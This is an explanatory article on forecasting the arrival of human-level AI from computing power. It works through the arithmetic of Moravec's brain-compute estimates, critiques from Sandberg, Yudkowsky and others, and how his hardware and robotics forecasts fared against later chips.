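# Forecasting AI's Arrival from Computing Power: Moravec's Method, Its Record and Its Critics

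## What a compute-based forecast claims

A compute-based forecast predicts that human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, will arrive when the computing power it needs becomes affordable. The forecaster estimates how much compute such an AI would need, often from what scientists know about the human brain. Compute can mean either the speed of a machine or the total amount of calculation it performs. The forecast is the year in which computers would reach the estimated amount if their historical growth continued.

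Researchers have reasoned this way since the 1970s. The best-known forecasts are by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who set out one version in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built a far more elaborate forecast for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, attacked this kind of forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined conversation with Moravec and his successors.

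### The three premises

1. The requirement: building the target system takes C units of compute.
2. The supply: developers can afford S units today, and S grows by a factor g every year.
3. The conversion premise: whoever has C units of compute gets the target system.

Forecasters argue at length for the requirement and the supply but usually leave the conversion premise unstated. Moravec came closer than most to stating it. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a chapter of his book on robots, opens with the claim that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power". His reason was that, in his experience, AI programs improved at about the rate that researchers acquired faster machines.

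Defining C is difficult. A forecaster needs to know the compute requirement, which is the least compute with which people in a given year could build the system, given what they then know. But forecasters can only estimate other quantities, such as the number of operations a brain performs each second. A quantity taken from biology for this purpose is a biological anchor, and the conversion premise links the anchor to the requirement. One could instead define C as whatever compute people will turn out to need. The conversion premise would then be true by definition, but no measurement of a brain would yield C, so the uncertainty would only move from the third premise to the first.

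### Rates, totals, training and running

Compute figures can be rates or totals, and confusing the two produces errors of many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A rate is the speed of computation, which Moravec gave in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. The modern unit is FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single floating-point arithmetic operation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks the FLOP per second that a graphics chip delivers for each inflation-adjusted dollar of its price. A total is the amount of computation done, measured in FLOP. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises it, puts the largest training runs of 2025 at probably more than 10^26 FLOP.

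Moravec's 1998 figure for the whole brain was 10^14 operations per second. A machine running at that rate would take about 32,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. The two figures don't conflict, because the first is a rate for running an AI and the second is a total for training one.

Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and running it (also called inference) is the computation it uses afterwards. Moravec saw that the two could be done on different machines. He imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, processing training data and passing the results on to the robots. But he based his dates on the machine that would run the finished mind, which was a natural choice at the time. As Yudkowsky points out, a programmer in the 1980s who wanted a chess program wrote a search procedure and ran it, and enormous separate training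 phases became standard only with deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks. Cotra's forecast therefore uses the total computation needed for training as its requirement. The arithmetic below works for either kind of figure, provided that C and S are in the same unit.

### Moore's law

The supply premise usually rests on Moore's law, a name that covers several different claims. Gordon Moore, then head of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, each giving the number of components on an integrated circuit at the lowest cost per component. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he projected that this number would double every 12 months, reaching 65,000 by 1975, and in 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years.

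Moore counted components on a chip, whereas a forecaster of AI cares about how much calculation a given sum of money will buy. The two rose together for decades. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out this ambiguity in Moore's law and proposed restating it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Moravec had already plotted something close to that, the MIPS in $1,000 worth of computer since 1900. He read off a doubling time of two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. A forecaster who invokes "Moore's law" can mean any of these three growth rates, and the choice greatly affects the forecast.

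### Deriving the date

After t years, supply has grown from S to S × g^t. The forecast date is the moment when supply equals the requirement:

S × g^t = C

Dividing by S and taking logarithms gives the wait:

t = log(C/S) / log(g)

In words, the wait is the number of doublings that separate today's supply from the requirement, multiplied by the time that each doubling takes.

Bostrom started with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. His low estimate for the brain, taken from Moravec, was 10^14 operations per second. His high estimate, which counted every signal at every synapse, was 10^17. The low estimate is about 67 times the 1997 figure, or six doublings. That would take six years if computing power doubles every 12 months and nine if it doubles every 18, and Bostrom gave the range 2004 to 2008. The high estimate requires sixteen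 doublings, which would take until about 2014 or 2022 at the same two rates. Bostrom's own dates, 2015 and 2024, are a little later.

These dates are for the best machine in the world. S depends on which machine, and so which budget, the forecast assumes, and nothing in neuroscience settles that choice. Bostrom allowed up to another decade before researchers working on general AI would have that much power to themselves. Moravec doubted that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to make one artificial person when real people were so plentiful, so he forecast when the power would reach machines costing about $1,000. Cutting the budget by a factor of 20,000 adds a little over fourteen doublings, or about 14 years at the faster pace and 21 at the slower. In 1974, he had been thinking of an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*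 (Moravec, 2004).

So far C has stood still while the computers improved. In practice people also find better methods, which reach the same performance with less compute; this is algorithmic progress. Suppose that it cuts the requirement by a factor a every year. After t years the requirement is C/a^t, and the date is the point where a rising supply line crosses a falling requirement line:

S × g^t = C / a^t

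t = log(C/S) / (log(g) + log(a))

Treating better methods as extra hardware gives the same result. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from algorithmic progress since some base year, and it grows by a factor of g × a each year. Suppose the requirement is a million times today's supply, and supply doubles every 18 months. If the requirement never falls, the wait is 30 years. If the requirement also halves every two and a half years, the middle of the range that Yudkowsky attributes to Cotra's model, the wait drops to about 19 years. The formula assumes that there is a definite requirement and that it falls at a steady rate.

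### Why the method looks robust

The obvious complaint about all this is that nobody knows C to within a factor of ten, or perhaps a thousand. Forecasters have a good reply. Suppose that the true requirement is k times the estimate. The wait then grows by

log(k) / log(g)

and by nothing else. The size of the original gap has dropped out. A multiplicative error in the requirement becomes an additive delay, and a modest one if computers improve fast enough. With a constant requirement the delays come to:

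| Error in C | Supply doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 5 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |

If the estimate of the computing power needed is a thousand times too high or too low, the forecast date is off by a decade or two. An error that large would invalidate most other scientific estimates.

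Forecasters have relied heavily on the argument that even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the predicted date by relatively few years. Bostrom noted that raising his high estimate tenfold would add only three to five years. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the argument in a panel discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), after the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more complex than Kurzweil supposed. Kurzweil replied that an underestimate by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, a million by seventeen, and a billion by twenty-six. Those figures imply a doubling time of ten or eleven months, faster than any in the table.

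An error in the computing requirement shifts the forecast date by a fixed number of years, but an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion, so it affects the most distant forecasts most. In Bostrom's high case, a doubling time of 18 months instead of 12 delays the date by nine years on his figures. Underestimating the requirement about 500-fold would cause the same delay at the 12-month pace.

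There is no single growth rate today either. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. At that rate, a thousandfold error shifts the forecast by a little over four years. But much of the growth comes from spending, since training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. Computing performance per dollar improves much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that it has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. If budgets stopped growing and only the chips improved, the same thousandfold error would shift the forecast by about 17 years, with a range of 14 to 22 years across that interval. Even the 49% is an average over uneven progress, since performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new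 generation of Nvidia chips.

A careful forecaster can handle all of this by trying several growth rates and reporting a range. A forecast of "2020, give or take fifteen years" is very uncertain, but it is still informative because it places the date between 2005 and 2035.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The table applies only if some multiple of C would be enough to produce human-level AI. The formula gives the date when a developer can afford C units of compute, and treating that as the date of human-level AI requires the conversion premise. If the premise is false, the logarithm does not limit the forecast's error.

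If supply reaches C on schedule but nobody knows how to write or train the program, the target arrives only when somebody finds out, and the delay has no fixed relation to any error in C. Bostrom treated software as a separate question for this reason. He offered what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would need fifteen years to understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. If he had guessed fifty years, with knowledge rather than hardware setting the pace, his date would have moved back by thirty-five years. Errors about knowledge therefore shift the forecast year for year, whereas errors about compute shift it only in proportion to their logarithms. The method has a reputation for sturdiness because it focuses on errors about compute.

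More compute may shorten the search for a method, since researchers with faster machines can try more ideas. This is the most plausible defense of a loose version of the conversion premise, but it requires the forecaster to estimate how much the search is shortened, using evidence about research rather than brains. Some methods also stop improving even with more compute. If a developer has only such methods, no value of k is large enough, and the delay in the formula has no upper limit. The premise can also fail in the other direction. If engineers find a design that needs much less compute than the brain, the target arrives before supply reaches C, and the forecast is too late by an amount that depends on how efficient the design is.

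Widening the error bars on C does not repair this, because a range still assumes that some value in it would be enough. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imagined Moravec defends himself with the table's arithmetic, saying that three orders of magnitude are only ten years of Moore's law. The dialogue later supplies the reply that someone should have given the real Moravec, which is that even if he had the biology right, he did not know that people in the future could "put in X amount of compute and get out Y result".

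## How Moravec calculated his dates

Moravec revised his calculation several times over three decades. He raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second, and he went from expecting a national project to supply that power to expecting a home computer to do so. Both changes pushed his predicted dates later. The figures for 1974 and for his book *Mind Children* (1988) are ones he recalled in 2004, and the others come from his essays and papers of the time.

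| Version | Method | Brain, operations per second | Price of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 to 1978 | Switching by neurons, with vision as a second estimate | 10^12 | A few billion dollars (1974), $1 million (1976), $10 million (1978) |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | $10,000 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | $1,000 |

### Counting switches

In the early 1970s Moravec was working on computer vision at Stanford. The laboratory's PDP-10, the usual machine for AI research, executed about a million instructions per second, which was far too slow for vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec tried to work out how much more powerful computers needed to be, and gave two estimates in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*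 (1976).

For the first, he treated the brain as 40 billion switches. Each neuron is either firing or not, and can change once a millisecond. Specifying the next state of 40 billion switches takes 40 billion bits, so the brain's processing power is

40 × 10^9 bits / 10^-3 seconds = 4 × 10^13 bits per second

He measured the PDP-10 in the same way. Every microsecond it could execute one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations, which comes to 27 bits per microsecond. Different sequences of instructions often have the same result, so he reduced the total from 27 million bits per second to about 10 million. By this measure the brain was about four million times as powerful as the PDP-10, a ratio Moravec described as about a million. A million PDP-10s would execute 10^12 instructions per second, the figure he gave in 2004 for this period.

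The second estimate started from vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, the eye handles about ten images a second, and Moravec took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image. The visual system would then perform 10,000 operations a second on a million-point image. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this factor to 100,000 because a programmable computer can skip operations that a given picture doesn't need. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he reconciled the two estimates by noting that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so if matching vision takes 100,000 machines, matching the whole brain takes a million.

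The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Moravec had rounded one figure down by a factor of four and the other by a factor of sixteen, and he based the second rounding on judgement alone.

In 1976, Moravec noted that $1,000 would buy a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years, as cheap microprocessors were sold to a mass market, and tenfold in the next five. Human equivalence would then cost $1 million in about 1986. His own price chart showed prices falling only tenfold every five years, which would have made the cost $10 million. He returned to the slower rate in 1978, when he forecast a $10 million machine by the turn of the century.

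*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a computer file from May 1976 stored under McCarthy's initials and presumably written by him, is a sharp early criticism. The commenter doubted that current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the available power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also proposed a test: on Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 should be able to analyse one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and the newer KL-10 in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he could have demonstrated the solution slowly if speed were all that was missing.

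In the next version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec explained why slow demonstrations were so hard to produce. His program for steering a vehicle by camera took several minutes per image, and he often needed tens of images to see whether a change had helped. Testing an idea that made the program another 10 or 100 times slower would have taken days or weeks. His experience is evidence that faster machines shorten the search for a method, though it doesn't show by how much.

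### The retina as a conversion factor

In the mid-1980s Moravec stopped counting switches and started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, whose function he thought he understood. The retina detects edges and motion before it passes signals to the brain. Programmers had written robot vision software for similar tasks, which could be used to estimate how much computing the retina's work takes without working out how neurons do it.

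In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the retina's computing power at 10^9 operations per second, then scaled up by the number of neurons to get 10^13 for the brain. This implies that the brain has 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but estimates of the brain's neuron count varied widely at the time. In a parallel calculation in *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle used a hundred million nerve cells for the retina and ten billion to a trillion for the brain, which gives a ratio between 100 and 10,000.

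The 1998 version is the one that later writers usually cite. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and Moravec treated each as reporting on one small patch of the image, whether its brightness differs from its surroundings or has changed. The retina produces about ten such reports a second from every fibre. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one comparable detection. So:

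1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. That allows a volume of up to 0.05 cubic centimetres, which would make the brain only 30,000 times as large. This threefold discrepancy would shift his forecast by less than two years if computers double in power every year.

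The decision to scale by volume matters more. Moravec switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But the 1998 paper also gives counts of 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Scaling by those counts would multiply the retina's figure by 1,000 instead of 100,000, and the brain would need only 10^12 operations per second. Using volume therefore raised the requirement a hundredfold, which delays the forecast by about seven years at one doubling a year, or ten years at one doubling every 18 months.

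The estimate also depends on what kind of program the machine will run. Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He was assuming very efficient programs, each reproducing the overall effect of a group of about a thousand neurons. Such programs existed for edge detection, but nobody had a program that did what the brain tissue for memory, language or planning does, so nobody could count the instructions it would need.

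Moravec extended the figure to the rest of the brain because he thought neural tissue was probably much the same everywhere. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he conceded that most of the brain remained mysterious but said that all its neurons seemed to work about as hard as those in the visual system. The same year, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he redid the scaling by weight, at about 50,000 MIPS per gram, and called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". Open Philanthropy later commissioned a report comparing four estimation methods.

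### Deep Blue and the memory ratio

Moravec checked his figure of 100 million MIPS for the human brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second on specialised chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's speed, or about one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. If so, the near equality of Kasparov and Deep Blue supports the estimate Moravec based on the retina.

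Deep Blue's match against Kasparov only slightly supports Moravec's estimate that the brain is equivalent to 100 million MIPS. Nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess, and Moravec got his figure of one thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's power by the estimate he was checking. If he had put the brain at 10 billion MIPS, the efficiency would have come out at one part in 3,000, which is no less believable for an organ that evolved to do other things. The match does count somewhat against very low estimates, because a brain equivalent to only 1 million MIPS would have had less power than Deep Blue used on chess alone. Even this inference fails if a better program could have played equally well with fewer instructions per position.

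Moravec did a second check using the brain's memory capacity. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS, roughly the ratio computers had kept throughout their history. But Moravec explained that computers kept this ratio because buyers want machines that respond at a human pace. That explanation gives no independent reason to think that the brain's speed in MIPS must equal its memory in megabytes.

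### Sandberg's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, Robin Hanson and other readers challenged the 1998 paper in an exchange with Moravec. Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, thought estimates of the brain's computing power were fairly robust but saw several problems with how Moravec had reached his.

Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A MIPS figure varies with the benchmark and the processor's design, so it may be a poor way to compare two systems as different as a brain and a computer. Moravec replied to this objection that his numbers came from several standard benchmarks, which usually agreed to within a factor of two. His reply resolves the objection for comparisons between computers, but not for comparisons between computers and brains.

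Sandberg's more serious complaint was that the retina is untypical of the brain. Evolution has optimised it heavily, its structure is repetitive, and it has to be flat to work. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and might pack in much more computing. Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent. He added that his estimate for the brain could be too high or too low. It would be too high if evolution had made the retina unusually efficient because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin. It would be too low if evolution had found better designs elsewhere in the brain, where tissue doesn't need to be transparent.

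They also disagreed about whether to scale by volume. Sandberg put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This was backwards, because a smaller ratio gives a smaller brain estimate, 1 to 10 million MIPS instead of 100 million. Moravec didn't mention the error, but he defended using volume by arguing that two small neurons take about as much of an animal's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favor getting as much computation as possible from each unit of volume, whatever the size of the cells.

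Sandberg then made an estimate of his own from the cortex:

- The cortex has about 30 billion cells in columns of about 100, which he rounded to 10^8 columns.
- Each column connects to about 1% of the others, giving 10^14 links.
- Each link carries about 100 spikes (pulses) a second, giving 10^16 events a second.
- At one instruction per event, the cortex needs 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS.

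This is a hundred times Moravec's figure. It is also sensitive to rounding. Grouping 30 billion cells by the hundred makes 300 million columns, and the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, so the answer would be nine times higher without the rounding.

Moravec rejected counting neurons' switching altogether, though it had been his own first method, in 1976. How much useful computation that switching achieves can depend heavily on how the neurons are connected, and he cared about the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it". His position is better if the aim is to match what the brain does. He used the same reasoning to answer another reader, Paul Hughes, who thought that structures inside each neuron might raise the computing requirement a hundredfold. Moravec replied that the contribution of whatever happens inside the retina's neurons already shows in what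 the retina produces, unless the retina does something that nobody yet suspects.

That strength applies only to tissue whose output people can describe and reproduce. For the rest of the brain, Moravec had to assume a constant amount of computation per unit of volume, just as Sandberg had to assume one instruction per spike. Sandberg's estimate of 10 billion MIPS is 10,000 times a neuron-count estimate of 1 million MIPS. Computing power would take about 13 years to grow by that factor if it doubled every year, or about 20 years if it doubled every 18 months.

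### Why hardware would set the pace

Moravec needed the conversion premise to get from this to a date for human-level AI. He had two main arguments for the premise, one from the history of AI and one from evolution.

Moravec had watched robot vision improve as computers became faster. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS it could track complicated grey patches, as guided missiles do, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs that recognise printed characters became good in the late 1980s, when they had about 10 MIPS, and learned unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. Speech recognition improved in a similar way. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which could transcribe any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of specialised circuits.

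AI made disappointing progress from 1960 to 1990 even though general computing power grew about 100,000-fold, which was a problem for Moravec's argument. He replied that AI researchers had not received the extra power. In the early years, a few laboratories had some of the largest computers in existence. Later, funding fell and the number of researchers grew, so they moved to cheaper and cheaper machines that all ran at about 1 MIPS. A computer of that speed cost millions of dollars in the 1960s and $1,000 in 1990. The power available to each project started to grow only after that, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that could read text, recognize speech and drive vehicles followed within a few years.

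This account removes a strong piece of evidence against the conversion premise but is only moderate evidence for it, because more than computing power changed in the 1990s. As Moravec described it, programs that learned from data were replacing hand-written rules, and Sphinx II had learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. Faster machines made such learning practical, but researchers also had to devise the methods and collect the recordings.

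Chess is a better test, because computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines while most other AI researchers were limited to 1 MIPS. Chess programs rose from terrible play in the 1950s to the world championship. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore. But from the start, chess programmers could search through possible moves, a method that kept improving as computers got faster. Hanson objected that Moravec's other examples also came from fields that researchers already considered limited by computing speed.

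Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, agreed that speed was necessary but thought an intelligent machine also needed the right structure. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a human's, whereas AI's computers had been a hundred million times too weak. This comparison explains well why early AI failed, but it shows only that hardware was necessary, which Duch had already accepted.

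Moravec's argument from evolution addresses more directly whether enough computing power would be sufficient for AI. He pointed out in the 1970s that considerable intelligence had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals, which suggested that it required no improbable leap. In the 1978 version of his essay he argued more generally that if something evolved naturally, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. He compared AI to flight, which birds had shown to be possible but inventors with underpowered engines struggled to achieve, and remarked that "with enough power anything will fly". In 2000 he added that building intelligent robots this way needed no great theories. He argued that animals had reached human intelligence through small steps that each worked, and that robot builders could do the same with the history of the vertebrates as a guide.

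Evolution shows that blind trial and error can find a working design, but it puts no useful limit on how long engineers will take to find one. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec estimated that evolution had used up to 10^18 survival experiments, including failures. A laboratory running one experiment every second would need about 32 billion years to run that many. Moravec expected engineers to need far fewer, because they had already repeated much of evolution's work and could copy biological solutions. He may be right, but his calculation includes no estimate of how long their search would take.

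### The $1,000 machine

Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the brain's computing power and that their successors would exceed it in about ten years. He based his date on the $1,000 machine instead, because he expected physicists and engineers to keep the supercomputers busy and thought an artificial worker had to cost less than a human one.

Personal computers in 1997 provided a little over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of what Moravec required. Closing that gap takes 20 doublings, which would finish in 2017 if computing power doubled every year and in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months. Moravec forecast that home computers would reach the required power before 2030. His assumption about price therefore delayed the date more than using Sandberg's hundredfold higher estimate for the brain would have.

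David Villa, another commentator, thought that $20 million was cheap. He argued that governments had spent far more to test theories in particle physics, and that proving a machine could match a human mind was surely worth as much. If $20 million could buy a machine close to human intelligence, $30 or $40 million might buy one that surpassed it, and that machine could help design cheaper and better ones. Moravec replied that the cost would be in the hundreds of millions, since a supercomputer also needs staff and upkeep, and that too few people believed the project would be worthwhile. He noted that nuclear physics had also been an obscure interest with little money until the atomic bomb. He added that computing power grows only in proportion to spending but exponentially with time, so he was content to work patiently towards AI in around 2020.

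His answer makes the price premise a forecast about investors. The premise holds only while they doubt that AI is close. An impressive enough demonstration could bring the date forward by years, even if the brain estimate and the price of chips stayed the same.

The premise also fits poorly with Moravec's views on training. He compared the supercomputer with a single employee, but he knew that robots, unlike animals, can copy what another has learned. Developers spent months or years training the speech programs of the 1990s, and every customer then received a trained copy. Moravec imagined factory computers training robots in the same way. An expensive computer that trains millions of robots is a much better investment than one that imitates a single worker.

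Such a factory computer, with a thousand times the power of a robot's human-level brain, would run at 10^17 operations per second. If price rises in proportion to power, as Moravec assumed in his exchange with Hanson, it would cost about $1 million by the time the robot's brain cost $1,000. Training would then not delay his date, provided a thousandfold advantage was enough. He did not estimate how long the factory computer would have to run, so he gave no total for the computation that training would take.

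## How the forecasts turned out

Readers disagree about what date Moravec forecast, which makes his forecast hard to score. In the dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has him predicting that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. If he did predict that, he was wrong, but several readers of the dialogue, including the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replied that he never did.

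### The date Moravec gave

The dispute is about a sentence in *Mind Children*, where Moravec wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Both dates are for hardware. Yudkowsky derives strong AI in 2010 from the first date by applying the conversion premise that if human-level AI requires only a machine with the brain's power, it should arrive with the first such machine.

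Other passages in the book point to later dates. One section is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Moravec also wrote that the robots working beside people in half a century would reason much better than humans and have roughly equal senses and movement. Two summaries and a review of the book use these later dates and don't mention 2010. In the summary for *Mind Children* (1988), machines reach human equivalence within forty years. In the one for the 1990 paperback, they equal people in perception and action as well as reasoning within fifty years. The reviewer, writing for Street Tech, took the forty years as a forecast of computing power.

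Moravec also had a reason not to expect AI from the first sufficiently powerful supercomputer. He recalled in 2004 that by the mid-1980s he had come to think nobody would build a supercomputer for AI.

Moravec made the reasoning explicit in 1998, in a toy model he sketched for Hanson. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. They succeed in year 20, when their ordinary computers become powerful enough. He then considered firing all but ten of them and giving each of the ten a supercomputer costing $10 million a year. Those machines would be powerful enough in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error by then. So he held a looser version of the conversion premise, in which AI would follow once thousands of people had adequate machines, rather than automatically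 from the first one.

Year 20 of the model falls close to 2020, and in the same exchange Moravec wrote of "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". He was more cautious a year later in *Rise of the Robots* (1999), where he forecast a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. A summary of his book *Robot* (1999) gives the same date. He allowed 30 or 40 years for computers to improve a millionfold, although at the yearly doubling he reported for the 1990s, this would have taken only 20.

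Moravec's writings therefore support about 2028 as his 1988 forecast, about 2020 as his 1998 forecast and 2040 as his 1999 forecast. None of them supports 2010. The forty-year heading was already in the 1988 book, which weakens a possible reply on Yudkowsky's behalf that Moravec moved his dates later after ten more years had passed.

Yudkowsky's dialogue thus opens with a forecast that Moravec didn't make, though Moravec made others that failed. In 1976 he expected human equivalence to cost $1 million by about 1986, and in 1978 he expected a $10 million machine to reach it by the turn of the century. His casual remark about 2020 was also wrong.

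### Computing power arrived roughly on time

Moravec forecast that computing power of ten trillion operations per second would be available for $10 million before 2010. This came true at least five years early and at a lower price. He noted in 2004 that several supercomputers had passed that speed by the early 2000s. Virginia Tech had just connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over ten trillion operations per second. Yudkowsky credits Moravec with nearly getting the supercomputer right, but dates the first machine capable of that speed to 2008, which is several years too late.

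Moravec's 1978 forecast was also roughly right about hardware. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations per second, or a million MIPS. By his own account, the best supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and performed a few million MIPS, so $10 million bought roughly a million MIPS shortly before the turn of the century. Human-level AI did not follow. Moravec could explain this by saying that physicists, rather than AI researchers, had the machines, or that his estimate for the brain had been too low. By then he had raised that estimate a hundredfold.

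Whether Moravec's forecast for the $1,000 machine has come true depends on what counts as an operation. His 1998 target was 100 trillion instructions per second in a home computer before 2030. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3080, a graphics card launched in 2020 at $699, performs about 30 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and nearly 120 trillion on 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for most neural networks. The RTX 5080, launched in 2025 at $999, performs about 56 trillion at 32 bits. The hardware arrived about ten years early if 16-bit operations count. At 32 bits, it was within one doubling of the target in 2025, or two if the $1,000 must also buy the rest of the computer.

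Graphics cards reach these speeds only when they can apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Moravec counted instructions on general-purpose processors, which can run any program at close to full speed. He based his estimate on the retina's edge detection, which suits a graphics card very well, but nobody knows whether all the brain's other work does too.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Price | Due | Outcome |
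|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 10^12 | $10 million | About 2000 | Roughly on time |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | Before 2010 | By 2004, for $6 million |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | By 2030 | By 2020, for the graphics card alone |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | Before 2030 | 2020 at 16 bits, close by 2025 at 32 bits |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | 2023 | Missed |

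Moravec extrapolated hardware prices over roughly twenty to forty years and was rarely off by more than a few doublings. Few technology forecasts do as well. Kurzweil did worse, for reasons explained below.

### Robots did not keep up

Moravec also forecast what machines would be able to do, and some of the dates he gave have passed. *Mind Children* predicted, as one reader's review points out, that a general-purpose robot usable in the home would be available within ten years, but nobody was selling one in 1998.

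Moravec then expected robots to match lizards in perception and movement by 2010. They would be as big as people, run at about 5,000 MIPS, and do simple chores such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. Small robot vacuum cleaners would come first, learning their way around a home and returning to a dock to recharge. Robot vacuum cleaners were selling well by 2010, but no company offered a machine that could do the other chores.

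Lack of computing power doesn't explain the miss. High-end desktop computers had reached 1,000 MIPS by 1999, and the 5,000 needed for a lizard was a little over two doublings away. Even at Moravec's slowest rate, one doubling every two years, robot builders had that much power by about 2004, at least six years before his deadline.

Moravec wrote that if his assumption about computing power was wrong, people would someday find particular animal or human skills that robots still lacked after their computers had become powerful enough to match the whole brain. In 2010, robots had computers powerful enough, by his own conversion figures, to match a lizard's brain, but they still lacked some of a lizard's skills. Yudkowsky uses the same kind of test in his dialogue, arguing that if matching evolution's hardware made the rest easy, existing supercomputers should do better at matching spiders' agility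 and vision.

There are two reasonable defenses of the forecast. One is that Moravec's figures for animals were too low. If Sandberg was right that the brain needs a hundred times as much computing power as Moravec thought, and the same is true of lizards, the requirement becomes 500,000 MIPS and the hardware arrives between about 2008 and 2017, depending on the doubling time. But that correction would also delay human-level AI. The other defense is that hardly anyone was trying to build such robots. Moravec counted only a few dozen small research groups working on them in 1999, and his forecast relied on sales of simple machines to fund better ones. This defense may well be correct, but it means the date depended on a market as well as on computing power.

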